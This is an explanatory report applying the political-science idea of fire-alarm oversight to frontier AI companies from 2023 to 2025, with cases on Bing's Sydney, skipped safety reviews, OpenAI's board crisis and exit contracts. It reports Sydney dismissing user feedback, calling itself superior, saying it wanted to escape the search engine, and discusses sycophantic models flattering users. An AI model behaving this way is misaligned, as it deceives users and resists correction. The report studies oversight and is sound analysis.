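# Who raised the alarm about problems at frontier AI companies, 2023 to 2025

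## What fire-alarm oversight is and how to judge whether an alarm worked

Between 2023 and 2025, many problems at the leading AI companies came to light because someone outside government reported them. Employees spoke up, users posted what chatbots had written to them, journalists investigated, families sued, and independent researchers ran tests. Official inspectors found few of these problems. Political scientists use the term fire-alarm oversight for a system in which the overseer waits for affected or informed third parties to report a problem, then acts on the report. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer looks for problems itself through inspections, tests or audits, whether or not anyone has complained. An alarm is a report of a problem that reaches someone able to act on it. It can be internal, like a memo to a manager, or public, like a newspaper story.

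Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and most people know them through their chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains the overlapping stages of development, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI carries out the later ones. To train a chatbot, a company has a model learn from a huge amount of data, much of it from the internet, and then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, the company scores them, and the model is adjusted so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. To test the model, staff run it through fixed sets of questions, experts converse with it or try to provoke harmful behaviour (red teaming), and a small number of users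 may get the new version in an A/B test, which compares measured results between two versions of a product. To release the model, the company switches users over to it, usually with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message). For big launches, the company also publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

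McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), two American political scientists, proposed the distinction in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. The United States Congress writes broad laws and leaves federal agencies to fill in the details, and critics had long complained that it then stopped watching. According to McCubbins's later restatement, *Abdication or Delegation?*, the critics argued, among other things, that oversight benefits everybody, so no single member has much incentive to do it, and that government has grown too complex for legislators to follow. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics had overlooked a kind of oversight in which Congress relies on interest groups and constituents to complain. As Bawn (1994) summarises their argument in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, the prospect of such complaints is enough to deter some agencies from straying.

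The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) quotes the original definitions of police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" on its own initiative, to find and remedy violations and to discourage new ones. The manual's example is the yearly budget hearing. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up "a system of rules, procedures, and informal practices" through which citizens and organised groups can examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating Congress's goals, and seek remedies from the agency, the courts or Congress. Fire-alarm oversight in this original sense therefore requires someone to set up a way for people to complain, and being willing to listen counts for little without one.

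The manual's example of a fire alarm is the 2014 scandal over veterans who died while waiting for care. CNN and other media reported on the waiting lists, and Congress investigated and passed legislation. Real cases often combine fire alarms with oversight by officials whose job includes looking for problems. In this one, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs also reported on the waiting lists.

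According to McCubbins, legislators have reason to prefer alarms because patrols take time and may find problems that no voter minds. A complaint shows that somebody minds, and the legislator who fixes the problem can claim credit. He also thought alarms were more likely to secure compliance, since they bring rewards and sanctions aimed at particular conduct. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a student summary of the 1984 article, gives another argument, that Congress states its goals so ambiguously that violations are hard to detect until a third party complains. This argument applies fairly well to chatbots, since nobody could list in advance every way a conversation might go wrong.

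Most of these advantages, though, belong to the legislator. When a fault harms people who never find out about it, or harms everyone a little, no constituent will be grateful to the politician who fixes it, so on this account a politician loses nothing by missing it. The description of Congress is also open to dispute. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite a line of research finding that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies. The distinction between patrols and alarms still holds, but the idea that a sensible overseer can mostly do without patrols looks weaker.

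### When an overseer can learn from an alarm

A complaint is worth having only if the overseer can learn something from it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, start from the ways a legislator can find out what an agency is up to. She can monitor it directly, which eats up time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating. She can ask the agency, which knows the most and may prefer to keep quiet. Or she can listen to a knowledgeable third party, who costs her little and may be lying. (For an AI company the equivalents would be an audit, a system card and a whistleblower.)

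Their model is a game between a reporter and an overseer. An agency has proposed a policy, and the overseer must choose between it and the status quo without knowing exactly what the proposal would do. Both policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and each player wants the outcome nearest their own favourite point. The reporter knows the proposal's position and tells the overseer that it is either better or worse for her than the status quo. With probability *v*, a verifier then reveals the truth, and a reporter who has lied pays a penalty *t*. The overseer may also pay to investigate for herself before she decides.

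The average penalty for a lie is therefore *t* × *v*. If the penalty is 0.4 and the chance of verification is one in four, the average penalty is 0.1. The reporter can gain at most the distance between the proposal and the status quo by swinging the decision, so the reporter cannot gain from lying if the two are less than 0.1 apart. An overseer who hears "worse" still can't be sure that the proposal is worse, but she can rule out that it is better by less than 0.1. Modest penalties deter only small lies, because the reporter has more at stake in large ones.

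Lupia and McCubbins identify four conditions that help an overseer learn from an alarm: lying is penalized, an informed person has visibly given something up to act, the reporter probably wants the same outcome as the overseer, or someone may check the message. Apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. If all four are missing, the overseer learns nothing from the alarm, and unless she has the resources to monitor directly, she has in effect given her authority away. Their companion article, *Learning from Oversight*, also derives the conditions under which delegating power amounts to abdicating it. For an alarm to work, the reporter has to be informed and the overseer needs some reason to believe the report.

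### The chain an alarm depends on

Credibility is only one of several things an alarm needs to do any good. Someone must be able to see the problem, recognise it as a problem, bear the consequences of reporting it, convince a listener, and reach a body with the power to act.

Users can see a chatbot's replies but not what the company's tests found or who overruled whom before a launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits cover internal deployment, information security and safety decision-making, areas where hardly anyone except staff could raise an alarm. Congress addressed the same difficulty in its agencies with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It requires an agency to give notice that it is considering a new policy, take comments, and connect its decision to the evidence, which gives outsiders something to watch. Chatbot users had no comparable guarantee. OpenAI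 wrote that it did not proactively announce an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

People can see a fault without recognising it, and they recognise some faults much more readily than others. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, illustrate this bias with students, who complain to the professor when a teaching assistant gives them an unexpectedly low grade but never when the grade is unexpectedly high. They draw the point from the economist Canice Prendergast, who analysed agencies whose clients protest when they lose a benefit but not when they receive one they don't deserve. Users will complain when a chatbot refuses a reasonable request. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, is more like the undeserved high grade, so users are less likely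 to complain about it.

Staff are better placed to recognise trouble, but they can risk far more by reporting it. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), employees might hold back even from reviewers the company itself has invited, because they may fear breaching a confidentiality agreement, their disclosures may expose the company to liability, and they may share in the rewards of a launch or a rising valuation. Ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of illegal activity, as *Certified Safe* (2024) notes, so it depends on regulation that makes the conduct illegal. It does not protect an employee who thinks a launch is reckless but lawful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats whether to protect contractors as a central open question, because wider protection brings more accountability and more expense. Congress has at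 times made it easier to complain to its own agencies. Lupia and McCubbins mention broad rights to sue and federal offices that help consumers pay for a challenge.

Somebody then has to believe the report. Bawn observes that people who raise alarms are by definition affected by the decision, so their word is not automatically credible. Cameron and Gordon conclude that an election challenger's accusations inform voters only when voters can check them with almost no effort; otherwise the accused can call them fake. Chatbot faults are fairly easy to check, because a sceptic can often put the same question to the same model, at least until the company changes it. An account of a private meeting is hard to check without documents or a second witness. People who raise alarms can also lose credibility by doing so too often. Cameron and Gordon describe research on courts in which a dissenting judge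 with extreme views sounds the alarm so often that the higher court stops listening.

A company can favor good test results over a warning, even when the person raising it is knowledgeable and has no obvious motive to mislead. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's own expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. It later called this the wrong decision.

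The last link is power, and here the analogy with Congress is weakest. Congress can cut an agency's budget, reorganise or abolish it, compel testimony and impeach its officers. Agencies know this and adjust their conduct beforehand. But Hall and Miler (2008) stress that these institutional controls sometimes fail unless individual legislators decide to intervene. Most AI alarms of 2023 to 2025 reached only the company or the public. An alarm that reaches only the company is like a citizen's complaint about an agency that goes only to that agency. Members of the public can embarrass a company, stop using its product or, if injured, sue, but they cannot order it to withdraw a model.

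Companies made some provision for receiving reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that about half of the published AI developer safety and security frameworks it examined described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Some companies also paid users for reporting flaws. These public commitments may differ from what happens internally. The California report argues for sending reports more widely, since models from different developers may share a vulnerability and a warning to one developer leaves the others exposed.

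The European Union's AI Act comes closer to an alarm in the 1984 sense. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes four outside channels in the Act: alerts from a scientific panel, protected whistleblower reports, citizens' complaints to market surveillance authorities, and complaints to the EU's AI Office from firms that build on another company's model. The Act also requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents themselves. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty helps guard against "unknown unknowns", dangers that regulators have no means of learning about, but warns that its effectiveness depends on what counts as a serious incident.

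A chain of five links can fail often even when each link is fairly strong. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about one problem in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In practice the links are not independent. Employees see the most but also have the most to lose by talking, while users can talk freely but see little.

### Measuring how well an alarm worked

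To judge an episode, we need to know who noticed the problem first, who made it public, how long that took, what the company and the authorities then did, and what the alarm missed. The last question matters because the response to an alarm can reduce a visible symptom without fixing its cause.

A problem's timeline has three lags. The detection lag runs from the start of the problem until someone first notices it. The disclosure lag runs from then until the public learns of it. The response lag runs from public disclosure until the company fixes or withdraws what was wrong.

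In an invented case, a company releases an update on 3 March that makes its chatbot give wrong doses for a common medicine. A pharmacist notices on 10 March and writes to the company, which does nothing. A newspaper prints the story on 14 April, and the company withdraws the update on 16 April.

| Lag | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 March | 10 March | 7 days |
| Disclosure | 10 March | 14 April | 35 days |
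| Response | 14 April | 16 April | 2 days |

Patients got wrong doses for 44 days, and the company had the pharmacist's letter for 37 of them, but the response lag alone would make the company look quick. New evidence can also change the dates. Suppose a lawsuit later produces an email showing that an employee spotted the error on 5 March. The detection lag would shrink to 2 days and the disclosure lag would grow to 40, even though the patients' experience was the same. Court records and late disclosures can change the dates of real episodes in this way, so a short disclosure lag sometimes means only that evidence of earlier detection has not yet come out.

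A list of alarms that fired cannot by itself show how well alarms work, because it leaves out the problems for which no alarm was raised. Suppose twenty alarms ring in a year and every one leads to a fix. That is a very good record if the companies had twenty-two serious problems that year, but if they had two hundred, alarms caught only one in ten. This selection problem also makes the average detection lag too short, because a fault that began in 2024 and that nobody has noticed yet has no lag to include, so the slowest cases drop out.

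A list of confirmed problems leaves out some evidence for alarms and some against them. A company that expects exposure may drop a reckless plan before anyone hears of it, so that success goes unrecorded. The list also omits false reports that took up investigators' time. Patrols can fill part of this gap, because an inspector who examines a random sample can count the faults in it that nobody had reported. Frontier AI companies received little official inspection of any kind from 2023 to 2025, so estimates of what went undetected have to rely on less direct evidence.

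## Warnings inside OpenAI and Microsoft in 2022 and 2023 that the public learned of later

In 2022 and 2023, people inside OpenAI and Microsoft, its main backer, knew about several serious problems months or years before the public did. Some of them told a colleague or the board, and a few customers reported problems on a support forum. Most of the details came out when journalists obtained internal documents or when Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, took the company to court.

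### Microsoft's chatbot test in India

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, that could hold a conversation. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023) lists GPT-4 among the technologies behind it. OpenAI did not release GPT-4, then its most capable model, under that name until March.

The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such models before release. In a 2023 description of its safety practices, Microsoft said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model crossing one would be reviewed before its first release or before it went into a product. Microsoft said the process began in 2021 and that models including GPT-4 had gone through it.

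When Microsoft said it had reviewed GPT-4, it did not mention that people in India had used the model in 2022 without the review board's clearance. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to Madhyamam's summary of their investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without telling users which model they were talking to. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a meeting of OpenAI's board at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not brought it up. Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time, so it is unclear how much Altman knew when OpenAI's board met. Microsoft's claim may still be accurate, since the review board could have reviewed the model after the test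 in India began.

At least two people who tried Microsoft's chatbot before its public launch complained about it. On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the feature. Sydney had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia, and when Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that this was useless because nobody would listen (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). It also rejected feedback altogether and called itself "perfect and superior" (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*). Another user wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). The Microsoft representative who answered on the forum didn't understand the post and asked whether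 it was about Bing.

Mollman could not verify the replies, and Microsoft would not comment on them. They are probably genuine, because a hoaxer in November would have had to guess how Bing would behave in February. The model Gupta was talking to is much less certain. Microsoft said in February 2023 that its Indian tests had begun in late 2020 and used "earlier models". It has since confirmed that it also tested GPT-4 in India, but GPT-4 may not have written these replies. So although the thread is good evidence that the Indian trial produced hostile conversations, it does little to show that a Deployment Safety Board review of GPT-4 would have prevented them.

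### The public episode of February 2023

Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on 7 February 2023, and within days users were posting screenshots of its replies on Reddit. By 16 February the news agency AFP had reported on the screenshots, in an article carried by The Jakarta Post (2023). Users described a chatbot that insisted the year was 2022 and told someone who doubted it that they had "not been a good user". When AFP asked the chatbot about a news story on its wild claims, it called the story a smear campaign. The New York Times then published a front-page conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it was called Sydney, wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him.

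Microsoft responded quickly, capping the length of conversations by 21 February because, it said, very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. The limit was five turns when Windows Central published *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The chatbot also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft evidently considered these changes enough, because the Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023) reported on 22 February that the company was extending the chatbot to phones.

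Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The company had already been running a test outside the lab for more than two years. On 19 February Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, of the data-mapping firm Nomic, posted on Mastodon pointing out Gupta's thread. Parakhin later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

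Gupta's post was public from the day it went up, but for twelve weeks nobody who would have understood it read it. It hardly counts as an alarm, since it got no further than a support agent who had apparently never heard of the product. Microsoft could have fixed this easily, perhaps with a line in the support staff's instructions saying that a chatbot called Sydney existed and where to send complaints about it.

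Users could not see that a review had been skipped, so the February uproar revealed nothing about it. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. A year later Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that some staff believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without testing it properly.

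Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's claim, and the denial affected how it was covered. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers hoping for dramatic allegations that they would be disappointed, noting that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft disputed it. This was a reasonable way to treat an unsupported claim at the time, but only Microsoft, the company he was accusing, could easily have verified it. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

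### What OpenAI's directors knew before they dismissed Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, so directors who received a warning had the power to act on it. However, they relied on the chief executive for much of their information.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when ChatGPT launched, testified in 2026 that the board learned of the launch on social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She had said the same publicly in May 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release and the lack of communication around it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence, but it is consistent with Toner's.

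*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists other things the directors found out late. Altman had said the joint safety committee had approved several changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He had not told the board about the unapproved test in India. He also personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million, though he said he did not benefit from it.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, was collecting evidence against Altman. He testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he told the independent directors about his concerns, and one or all of them then asked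 him for supporting screenshots. The first page of the resulting 52-page document accuses Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Murati had also told board members of her doubts about him.

Up to this point, raising concerns internally had worked fairly well. Two of the company's most senior people, who had a lot to lose, took their concerns to the body that could act on them, and it asked for proof before acting.

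### Why the board's explanation failed

The board voted on 16 November 2023 to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. It explained in a public statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving an example.

The directors were now the ones raising the alarm, to OpenAI's staff, investors and the public. They made a serious accusation against Altman but wouldn't say what he had been dishonest about. They also didn't share Sutskever's 52-page document, which could have supported the charge, so their audience had nothing to check.

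Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reports. This made the complaint hard to explain briefly, because any one instance can sound like an ordinary office quarrel. A detailed explanation would probably also have exposed Murati and Sutskever as its sources, just when Murati had to run the company.

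McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). At one meeting, Murati and other executives said they would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Murati wanted Altman to stay. She testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

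Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and many were ready to follow him to Microsoft. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, which does not imply that the memo was wrong. To people outside the boardroom, however, his signature must have looked like a withdrawal of his accusation.

Altman returned to his job within days. McCauley and Toner, two of the directors who had listened to the warnings about him, left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

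OpenAI had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal, and in March 2024 it published a summary of the findings, though not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI has relied on this last finding ever since, and it counts against the popular story that the board had discovered some dangerous new technology. The finding is less reassuring about oversight, because if a chief executive misstates which changes a safety committee has approved, the directors have a problem with his candour and also don't know which safety reviews took place.

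### What witnesses said under oath in 2026

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, so they questioned several people involved in his dismissal, although the case was not about safety reviews.

Murati gave the most specific testimony about a safety review. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she testified Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". TokenFeed, a machine-written news digest and a weak source, adds that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and made sure the model went through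 the board anyway. If so, she raised an alarm internally and it worked, without anyone outside noticing.

This account may conflict with a claim by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo. He asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. The expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The expert was answering a hypothetical and was not there to establish the facts. If Murati meant GPT-4 Turbo, her intervention would mean that the model did get its review.

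Murati presented her complaint as one about management. She testified that her concern was that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Altman rejected the way Musk's lawyers portrayed him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI argued throughout that Musk was suing to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

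On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Altman had misled the board or misreported legal advice, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes the witnesses' testimony on those points.

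### The theft from OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023, a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported the theft on 4 July 2024.

OpenAI's reasons, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024), were that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and that the company believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. It therefore saw no threat to national security. These reasons are respectable if the facts are right, but OpenAI relied on its own investigation. By not calling in the FBI, it passed up the most obvious way to have someone else check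 its conclusion about who the hacker was.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, drew a different lesson. He sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He worried less about this hacker than about what a more capable one could take.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. The company told the Times that the dismissal was unrelated to the memo (Morris, 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*), and he was reportedly fired for leaking information. On a podcast in June 2024, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. SecurityWeek's writer thought the memo was the more likely cause,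 but offered no evidence beyond the sequence of events. The dismissal came about a year after the breach, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection, though it doesn't rule one out. Colleagues considering a similar memo might still have taken the dismissal as a warning.

In the week the theft became public, OpenAI also had to fix a security flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. On 2 July 2024 an engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, pointed out on Twitter that the app stored users' conversations unencrypted, and OpenAI had patched it by 5 July. Anyone with the app and some technical skill could find that flaw and prove it to others, but outsiders had no way to learn of the forum theft until someone told them.

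### How old problems come out

The gaps between first notice and public disclosure varied a great deal.

| Problem | Someone knew by | The public learned | Gap | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney's hostile replies | 23 November 2022 | Mid-February 2023 | About 12 weeks | Users' screenshots |
| GPT-4 test in India without clearance | End of 2022 | June 2024, as a claim Microsoft denied | At least 17 months | A former OpenAI employee |
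| Doubts about Altman's candour | November 2022 | November 2023 in one phrase, May 2024 in some detail | 12 to 18 months | The board, then a former director |
| Theft from OpenAI's forum | April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | About 15 months | A newspaper report |

The public learned of the hostile replies first because the launch exposed many more users to the same behaviour. The other problems took a year or more to become public, and each did so only because someone with inside knowledge decided to talk.

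A listener can put more weight on testimony than on an anonymous tip, because a witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury and opposing lawyers with access to her emails are looking for lies. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, these conditions amount to a higher penalty for lying and a greater chance of verification. A court can also make people answer questions they have avoided for years.

But a trial brings out only what the parties find useful. Musk's lawyers had strong reason to ask about Altman's honesty, but less reason to ask whether Microsoft had a procedure for reading complaints from India. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made it clear that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers. The trial happened only because one of the richest people in the world had a grievance against OpenAI, so the public can't rely on similar trials to reveal other warnings.

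Leaks don't require a lawsuit and can cover anything a source knows. The New Yorker's investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including Sutskever's memos. Most leaks have less support, and a company can deny them, as Microsoft did. Leaks are also repeated, so a reader who finds the same story in a newspaper, a compilation and a courtroom may mistake one piece of evidence for three. Fortune (2025) reported that much of the material in the "OpenAI Files", a compilation of concerns about the company, had already appeared in the press. The witnesses against Altman had also shared information. Sutskever, Murati and Toner had been documenting his conduct together before his dismissal, and McCauley had heard much of the same material as a director. Their agreement in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had never compared notes.

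Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both former OpenAI researchers, also kept drawing attention to these problems. Their 2024 letter cited the premature deployment of GPT-4 and the 2023 breach, according to Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount*. They could speak more freely than colleagues who still worked there, though OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign nondisparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company.

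## OpenAI's exit contracts, the employees' open letter of 2024 and the whistleblower rules that followed

In May 2024, during a run of resignations by OpenAI's safety staff, the public first learned that the company's exit contracts gave it leverage over people who left. Former employees should otherwise be well placed to raise alarms about an AI company, because they know how it works inside and it can no longer fire them.

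### The departures of spring 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders' ability to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI) responsibly. OpenAI's stated goal is to build AGI, which it defines as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people.

Ilya Sutskever announced on 14 May that he was leaving too, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Jan Leike, who had led the company's superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned the same week. He wrote on Twitter on 17 May that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

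The superalignment team's job was to work out how to control AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured at the time, but Fortune reported that the team never got it. OpenAI disbanded the team after Leike and Sutskever left. William Saunders later told the Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

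Sutskever's warm farewell is hard to reconcile with the 52-page document he had given OpenAI's directors the previous autumn. He may have changed his mind or just wanted to leave on good terms. Outsiders didn't yet know that OpenAI's exit contracts could punish criticism, which was another reason to discount praise from people leaving the company.

### How the exit agreement worked

Many OpenAI employees earned more in equity than in salary. This equity was in units that gave them a share of future profits, and a unit "vested" once the employee had worked long enough to earn it. Because OpenAI was private, holders could not sell their units on a stock market. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that OpenAI organised and controlled.

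When employees joined OpenAI, they signed paperwork saying that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. Hardly anyone thought much about this, because a general release usually means only that two parties give up legal claims against each other.

Most employees signed the release they received on leaving, which also forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to tell anyone that the agreement existed. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, although the original paperwork allowed 60. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

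One former employee declined to sign and looked for a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him he would not be eligible for future tender offers, which would have left him with no way to sell them. Other clauses gave the company discretion to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

A court might well have refused to enforce the agreement, because a contract normally requires each side to give something new, and OpenAI was offering equity the employee had already earned in return for lifelong silence. But an employee would have had to risk a great deal of money to find out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when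 they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

### How the agreement came to light

Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit contract. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and few others in this report risked as much. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a person who reports a problem is easier to believe if they visibly give something up. Kokotajlo's refusal showed that he was sincere, though not that he was right about AGI.

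On 17 May Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed the agreement in Vox. The next day Altman said on Twitter that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the provision should never have been in the company's documents, and added "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper's second article, published on 22 May, cast doubt on Altman's statement. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* places the statement between extracts from the two articles.

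Piper had hundreds of pages of documents for the second article, some from former employees. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that spelled out the threat to vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023, as Business Insider also reported. Those papers contained several clauses that allowed OpenAI to cancel equity or block its sale.

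Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known about the clauses all along. His signature shows that he had every opportunity to know, but it doesn't prove that he did, since chief executives sign plenty of papers they haven't read closely. The clauses were also unusual enough that the lawyers who drafted them would probably have mentioned them to somebody senior. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not directly answer.

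In an internal message that leaked to Vox, Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay. OpenAI therefore knew of the problem by about mid-April. Yet Piper published exit documents, dated 29 April, that contained the same kind of terms, and OpenAI told its former employees nothing until her first article appeared.

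On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was releasing most of them from their nondisparagement agreements, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. The company made no firm promise about tender offers. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

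### How long the clause kept people quiet

Anyone who read their exit papers learned of the clause at once, so the detection lag was close to zero. If people were signing it from 2019, the disclosure lag was about five years. Within a day of the disclosure, Altman promised a change, and OpenAI released former employees from the clause five days later. The company could have done this at any time, because it only had to send letters.

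The secrecy clause explains most of the delay. People who had signed could not warn colleagues who were thinking of leaving, and those colleagues had no reason to negotiate over a line about a general release. Kokotajlo was not the only former employee without such an obligation, as Cullen O'Keefe said publicly that he had none either. But the story came out only when someone who had refused to sign was willing to talk about it.

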